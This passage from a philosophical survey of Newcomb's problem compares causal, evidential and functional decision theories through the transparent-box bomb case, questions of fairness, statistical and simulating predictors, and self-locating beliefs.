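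The updateless theory's advice depends on exactly what the predictor forecast. One commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that if she forecast what the agent would do with no bomb present, even the updateless theory would tell the agent to take the right box. Anyone would take the free box if there were no bomb, so a bomb would appear only by mistake. The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in the left box.

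In this version, people who would take the right box on seeing a bomb nearly always see one, and they pay $100. People who would take the left box nearly always find it empty and pay nothing. If losing L dollars would be as bad as burning to death, the policy of taking the left box has an expected cost of L divided by a trillion trillion, so it is the better policy unless L is more than a hundred trillion trillion. People who drive to a cheaper shop accept a much larger risk of death for a much smaller saving.

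The agent in the story has seen the bomb, so she will die if she follows the policy. MacAskill thinks it is absurd to recommend that. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who is certain what state she is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. CDT and EDT respect this principle, but FDT doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted a similar but milder verdict. Suppose a blackmailer mistakenly predicts that an agent will pay only 0.09% of the time. They hold that the agent should refuse to pay $1,000 to prevent a loss of $1,000,000, even when she has the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, because a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000.

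One reply from defenders of FDT is that the case is described with an error rate, which is information about people other than the one facing the bomb. Demski argues that nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents come to be in it. We should then evaluate a policy by how people who have it fare under that whole arrangement. By that standard, the left box is the best choice under the problem's own probabilities.

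Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general argument. If followers of CDT and EDT knew in advance that they would face two transparent boxes, they would bind themselves to leaving the thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. They support this with a case from Parfit. A driver who is very good at detecting lies finds a stranger dying in the desert. He will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they get there. Under CDT and EDT, she has no reason to pay once she is safe, so he leaves her to die. Many people who would take both transparent boxes think she should pay, although the two cases have the same structure.

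This is probably the defenders' best case, but it differs from the bomb case. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is someone who pays, whereas the agent who sees the bomb has gained nothing from her policy and will die if she follows it. Someone who accepts Gauthier's test could therefore pay the driver and still take the right-hand box.

Another reply is that the agent may not know she will burn. If the predictor worked by simulating her, and the simulation also saw a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking the left box will save the real person $100. But the commenter who raised this possibility thought it gave an agent who cares only about herself no reason to take the left box. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist whatever she chooses, and if she isn't, the left box will kill her. Another commenter answered that even a selfish person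 would have committed to taking the left box before opening her eyes. The first commenter agreed, but did not know what to say to someone who had never made that commitment and now preferred to live.

### Which people to count

Yudkowsky and Soares think we should judge a decision theory mainly by how much utility its followers achieve. MacAskill objects that they measure this inconsistently. He says they sometimes mean the total over an agent's life, sometimes the average if a dilemma recurs, and sometimes the expected utility at a time they don't specify. In the bomb case, which theory's followers achieve more utility depends on which players we count.

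| Players we count | Those who take the left box on seeing a bomb | Those who take the right box on seeing a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who plays | Pay nothing, except that one in a trillion trillion dies | Nearly all pay $100 |
| Only those who see a bomb | All die | All pay $100 |

Schwarz makes the same point about blackmail. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay a small sum do much better than those who refuse and face ruin. FDT agents do better on average only if we also count people who were never blackmailed because they would have refused to pay. Schwarz thinks it fairer to compare how theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them, and on that measure selfish followers of CDT generally do better. But he admits he can't prove that this is the right test. As with the average-winnings argument, which theory does better depends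 largely on whom we count.

Demski at least makes the choice explicit by saying that we should rank policies by their expected utility according to the prior. MacAskill objects that someone who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, should obviously order hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by her earlier beliefs was always to order whichever she turned out to prefer. This is a good answer, and it shows that an updateless agent can learn from experience. But an updateless agent chooses differently from an ordinary one only in cases like counterfactual mugging, where what she would do after one observation affects her payoff after another, and those are the cases in dispute.

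Yudkowsky and Soares also ask which theory we would want a beloved daughter to follow, and whether it would be strange to hide the correct theory from her for her own good. MacAskill replies that his answer depends on what he knows. If a long-dead predictor had filled her opaque box, he would want her to follow EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in it, but CDT if he had looked inside. He recommends using CDT to assess both acts and character, which lets him, like Parfit, approve of a disposition and still condemn an act that results from it.

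FDT agents may not always do better over a lifetime. In Schwarz's example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he should have children. A follower of CDT in his position has none and is happier. A defender can reply that families who follow FDT are more likely to continue, but that benefits each man's descendants, not the man himself. Greene would probably side with Schwarz, because the son can't influence his father by adopting a theory.

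People can also gain the advantages of FDT without following it. Schwarz notes that someone who follows CDT but enjoys revenge will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and so will rarely be blackmailed. This may explain why people evolved pride and a concern for others. Such motives wouldn't help in Newcomb's problem, where the agent cares only about money.

### What makes a problem fair

For any theory, we can imagine someone who punishes people for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, so they compare theories only on fair problems, in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care why people take one box, as long as they do so predictably.

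Greene similarly requires that the rule for handing out rewards not essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. If someone poisons every patient who takes a flu drug, the patients' deaths are not evidence of how well the drug treats flu. Greene's condition rules out Skalse's game, in which the contents of the opaque box depend on what a particular theory permits.

Excluding such games protects every theory equally, so it doesn't beg the question in favour of FDT. Yudkowsky adds that predictors needn't be contrived. A selfish driver who must spend $20 to rescue someone will look for a passenger who is likely to pay him $100, and doesn't care whether the passenger is rational.

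But it is hard to say exactly which games are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes anyone who does the same thing as a copy of a certain FDT agent. That agent always loses, while followers of other theories may win. The game seems unfair to her, although it punishes players only for what they do. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her results with those of a CDT agent playing against her own copy, but they don't know how to make such adjustments in general.

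Schwarz objects that FDT comes out ahead in many fair problems only if the word "depends" in their definition of a fair problem has a special meaning that suits FDT. If it means evidential dependence, EDT often does better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Greene's condition is less open to this objection because it doesn't use the word "depends", but Greene suspects that no single theory does best in every problem that meets the condition.

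Even a perfect definition of fairness would leave the bomb case unresolved. The predictor forecasts only which box someone will take, whatever her decision theory, so the problem is fair by Greene's condition and apparently by that of Yudkowsky and Soares. A defender of FDT will compare everyone who faces the problem and find that those who would take the left box do better on average. Someone who has just seen the bomb can reply that she wants to compare only people who have also seen it, and all of those who take the left box burn to death.

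## When causal reasoning itself favours one box

Defenders of FDT and updateless theories change the decision rule to reach the higher average payoff. But the causal rule may be right, and two-boxers may have misjudged what their acts cause. If taking one box helps bring about the million, CDT recommends it even in a single play. Whether it does depends on how the predictor works, which Nozick's story leaves open.

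### Predictors that use statistics

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes predictors that somebody could build. Such a predictor sorts people into categories by facts such as where they were born or whether they have studied philosophy, and finds out how often members of each category take one box. Because answers to hypothetical questions would not be reliable enough, the predictor has to convince a sample of people, by deception if necessary, that they face a real and accurate predictor, and then watch what they do.

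In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. The two accuracies become equal, at about 77.0%, if it instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. Other made-up populations allow accuracies of 70.7% and 94.1%. All of these are far above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT begin to disagree.

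A little experimental evidence suggests that this could work. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. No such program existed, but a simple rule applied to those answers would have been right about 70% of the time. Neal points out that this figure is probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

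A statistical predictor's overall accuracy may not apply to a particular agent. Neal describes a story in which an oracle, who is right 99% of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Her choice is therefore no evidence about what the box contains, and EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. But if she doesn't know her category (because it depends on her genes, say), or doesn't know how people in it tend to choose, the overall accuracy can still apply to her.

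Neal thinks people should take both boxes against a statistical predictor. Suppose someone predicts choices in a town of Norwegians and Italians with 80% accuracy, perhaps from church membership, library loans or bowling scores. Neal thinks an agent who knew exactly how her choice was connected with these records would clearly take both boxes. This is true whatever the connection is, so she should also take both when she doesn't know it.

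Ahmed's reply to the philosopher John Pollock also answers arguments of this kind. The agent's choice is evidence about the box only until she learns of the connections. Ahmed thinks she can therefore rationally choose differently in the two situations, and that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT. Neal's argument therefore depends on an intuition about cases, which he tries to build up from the example of the smoker with a lesion. He changes the example so that everyone has an equally strong desire to smoke and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. This rules out the tickle defence, but Neal still finds it clear that one should smoke.

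### One prediction for everybody

Neal also describes an "impersonal" version, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves every box empty if most would take both. Suppose an agent in Toronto knows that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and thinks these equally likely. If she takes one box, her probability that the share is 80% becomes

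(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Her choice is therefore evidence about the box, just as it would be with an individual prediction. EDT recommends taking one box, which has an evidential value of $800,000, against $201,000 for taking both. But nobody in Toronto gets rich by taking one box, because everyone's opaque box has the same contents. Two-boxers therefore always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Neal concludes that the average-winnings argument fails here.

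It fails if we look at only one city. We can add a second city of the same size in which most people choose the other way.

| | City where 80% take one box | City where 20% take one box | Both cities together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers' average | $1,000,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Two-boxers' average | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $201,000 |

One-boxers are much richer across the two cities combined because most of them live in the first. Neal acknowledges the same effect in a prisoner's dilemma when people come from groups with different rates of cooperation. The agent doesn't know which kind of city she is in, so an evidentialist will say the last column is the right one for her. The example still helps the two-boxer, because it is hard to believe that an agent affects how the rest of Toronto chooses by leaving $1,000 behind.

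### Predictors that simulate the agent

Neal doubts that statistics could ever make a predictor nearly perfect. Someone's choice may depend on whether she recalls a particular memory, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. To be right 99.99% of the time, a predictor would have to scan her brain and run a detailed simulation of her thoughts in a copy of the room.

This is far beyond present technology, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. But suppose a good enough simulation is possible and functionalism is true, so that anything that works as a mind does is conscious. The simulated person then has the same experiences as the real one and can't tell which one she is. Taking one box costs her $1,000 if she is real, but if she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to fill the real person's box.

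Let q be her probability that she is the simulation, and suppose she cares about the real person's winnings as much as her own. Then

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = q × $1,000,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000.

This is positive when q is above 1/1001, or about 0.001. Neal sets q at one half, which makes taking one box worth $499,500 more than taking both. The agent is weighing two possible causal effects without any evidential reasoning, as she does when predictors learn from past choices and her act may influence a later forecast.

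A causal decision theorist can resist this argument by rejecting functionalism and holding that a computer simulation has no experiences. Since she is having experiences, she would then know that she is real, and Neal agrees that she should treat such a predictor like a statistical one. A selfish theorist could instead reply that she should choose as if she were real and take both boxes, because a selfish simulation has no more reason to help the real person here than in the bomb case. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who has the real person's thoughts and might be that person. The argument also works with very little concern for the real person. If q is one half, she should take one box as long as she values a dollar for the real person at more than a thousandth of a dollar for herself.

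Neal raises the possibility that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since the agent can't be confident that the prediction came before her choice. In that case, he would say that Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect predictor is impossible. Either way, people drawn to one box when the predictor almost never errs may be responding to a case in which CDT also recommends one box. But Newcomb's problem needs only a modestly accurate predictor, and Neal accepts that modest accuracy doesn't require simulation.

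### Choosing beliefs about where one is

Someone might try to extend this approach to less accurate predictors. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask when CDT can recommend the best policy to an agent with suitable self-locating beliefs, or beliefs about which of several possible choosers she is.

A predictor that is right 75% of the time could work by tossing a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails, it simulates the agent to predict her choice. There is therefore one chooser after heads, the real agent, and two after tails, the real agent and her simulation. Under the self-indication assumption, the agent should give each position a probability in proportion to the expected number of agents in it. She therefore gives a third each to being real after heads, real after tails,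 and simulated. On a rival view, she has learned nothing about the coin, because she would have faced the boxes however it landed. She keeps the probability of tails at one half and gives only a quarter to being simulated.

The same method works for the running example. A predictor with 90% accuracy could simulate the agent with probability 0.8 and otherwise fill the box at random. The expected number of simulations is 0.8 and the expected number of real agents is 1, so under the self-indication assumption q is 0.8/1.8, or 4/9. The causal advantage of taking one box is

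4/9 × $1,000,000 − 5/9 × $1,000 ≈ $443,889.

Multiplying this by the 1.8 expected choosers gives $799,000, exactly how much more one-boxers earn on average. The assumption weights each position by how often someone occupies it, so adding up the causal effects of all the choices gives the value of the policy. CDT now has the same threshold as EDT and recommends one box when such a predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. On the rival view, the threshold is about 50.1%.

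The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had proved a general result of this kind in 1997. If the world depends on the agent's policy only through exact copies of her, CDT combined with the self-indication assumption always permits the policy that is best ex ante. Cooper and colleagues extend this to looser kinds of dependence. In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora takes a drug that wipes her memory and chooses on two separate awakenings, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. She reasons much as Dorothea does but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

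F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

We would get the same function if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each awakening, copied the majority choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would then be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea should be 6/7 confident that she is a simulation. CDT then permits her best policy, cooperating with probability 0.88.

Exact models of this kind exist only when the dependence is a suitable polynomial. Cooper and colleagues show that if it is merely continuous, a series of models with more and more simulations can approximate it. If it is differentiable, they need no simulations. The agent assigns more probability to "being" a part of the world the more strongly that part's behaviour varies with her policy, and CDT with these beliefs again permits the best policy. The proofs also assume that the agent randomises independently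 at each choice. When the dependence is discontinuous, no reasonable set of self-locating beliefs always makes the best policy permissible.

In this framework, CDT permits the best policy but does not recommend it over the others, because it permits every ratifiable policy. Dorothea may cooperate with probability 0.88, always defect, or cooperate with probability 0.36. Her expected utilities are about 2.19, 2.08 and 1.68 respectively, and the last is the lowest that any policy can give her.

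Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty if the predictor runs more than one simulation. Neal considers a predictor that runs three and follows the majority. An agent who might be any of the four choosers has a probability of 3/4 of being simulated, and her choice affects the forecast only if the other two simulations disagree. If each of them takes one box with probability p, then

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

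Neal shows that the best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983, which yields eight cents more than always taking one box. But if p is zero, the difference is −$250. An agent who expects her counterparts to take both boxes can't change the majority by herself, so under CDT she should take both too, and the real person leaves with $1,000. CDT therefore permits an agent to take one box almost every time, but doesn't recommend it if she expects her counterparts to take both.

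The beliefs themselves are also open to doubt. Someone whose predictor runs a detailed simulation of her has reason to wonder whether she is that simulation. If the predictor consults church records instead, she would have to give some probability to being, in effect, an entry in a table. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything she believes will behave as she does, whether or not it simulates her. A causalist can reply that this means choosing beliefs to fit the desired act. The proposal also measures dependence evidentially, by what the agent's policy indicates about the rest of the world. Few people would advise Joe to suspect that he is one of his own genes, yet the proposal would seem to apply equally to him, because his choice of career is evidence about which man is his father.

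### Whether action settles what counts as a cause

Price and Liu (2018) more radically question whether a causal decision theorist is entitled to say that her choice doesn't cause the box to be full. In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, they take an example from Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. He investigates for months and finds no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to go on saying it. If saying it costs tuppence, the man faces a Newcomb problem, since the envelope already contains a bill or it doesn't.

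In 1954 Dummett called this connection "quasi-causal", and by 1964 he was willing to speak of backward causation. If he was right the second time, CDT itself recommends paying the tuppence. Price and Liu think a causalist who disagrees faces a dilemma:

- She can define causation independently of rational action, for example by requiring causes to come before their effects. She then has to explain why a rational agent should care about causation, so defined, in a case where people who ignore it foreseeably get rich.
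- She can say that an act causes an outcome when it would be rational to perform the act as a means to the outcome. She then can't use causal facts to show that one-boxing is irrational, because she would have to settle what is rational first.

Price and Liu think that a causalist who grants that one-boxers get rich has described a case in which our ordinary notion of causation is in doubt, so she can't simply stipulate that causation works normally there. Nor does it help her to say that a one-boxer would have been richer if he had taken both boxes. Price and Liu reply that this counterfactual is as disputed as the causal claim, since the one-boxer can say that if he had taken both, the opaque box would have been empty.

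Price and Liu support this with an analogy. Normally, an agent who knows that a coin is fair should be 50% confident of heads. But if a reliable crystal ball shows the coin landing tails, she would be foolish to bet on heads at even odds. Lewis treated this as an exception to the rule that confidence should follow chance, while Ned Hall said that the chance must be unusual. Both would rely on the crystal ball. Price and Liu think we can likewise say either that CDT has exceptions or that causation is unusual in Newcomb's problem, and that the difference is only terminology.

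Of the attempts to keep CDT, only this one uses the average winnings as a premise. The winnings are supposed to show that taking one box is an effective way to get the million, and therefore a cause of getting it. But Price and Liu don't accept every correlation as causal. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, people who give up smoking to avoid cancer will get it just as often as other smokers, so giving up isn't an effective way to avoid it.

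That test is useful, but it makes the argument depend on the predictor's method. Dummett himself required that there be "no alternative (causal) explanation" for the pattern. Neal's statistical predictors have an ordinary causal explanation, since people's backgrounds influence both their choices and the data the predictor collects. To say that an agent in Toronto causes her box to be full, we would have to say that she causes strangers in an earlier sample to have taken one box. A causalist can add that making randomly selected people take one box would not increase the share of their boxes that are full.

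Price and Liu could ask why an agent who chooses for herself should care what would happen under random assignment. The causalist's best answer is probably that random assignment, as in drug trials, separates what an act does from what kind of person performs it. This criterion has an obvious practical use, so the first side of the dilemma is less uncomfortable than Price and Liu suggest.

### Spohn on when the decision happens

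The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box because the agent's decision comes before the prediction. As Neal reports the argument, this is true even if she first thinks about the problem after the predictor has filled the box, because thinking about it only reveals a view already latent in her. Her decision can therefore cause both the prediction and her later act. In the simulation argument, by contrast, a chooser influences either the real act or the prediction but never both, as Cooper and colleagues point out.

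If Spohn is right, a one-boxer needs neither a simulation nor a commitment made before the prediction. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion, which is why the story must give the agent time to think after the predictor has finished. Spohn could answer that a good predictor foresees where her thinking will lead. But then only a disposition exists beforehand, and she can't go back and change it. A decision in the sense of her latent view can cause the box to be full, but she isn't making that decision now, and one she reaches by deliberating in front of the boxes comes too late to affect what is in them.

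### An agent who doesn't know the method

An agent in the running example may know the predictor's accuracy without knowing how it works. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that it uses simulation, and that if it does, she is as likely to be the simulation as the real person. Then q is 0.01, and taking one box has a causal advantage of

0.01 × $1,000,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $9,010.

So even a slight suspicion can make one-boxing the right choice under CDT, if she cares about the real person and isn't also moved by equally strange possibilities, such as that there is no real person and no money. Her reason doesn't depend on how much other one-boxers have won. If she learned that the predictor only uses church records and library loans, taking both boxes would be the right choice under CDT, even though one-boxers would still be just as far ahead on average.
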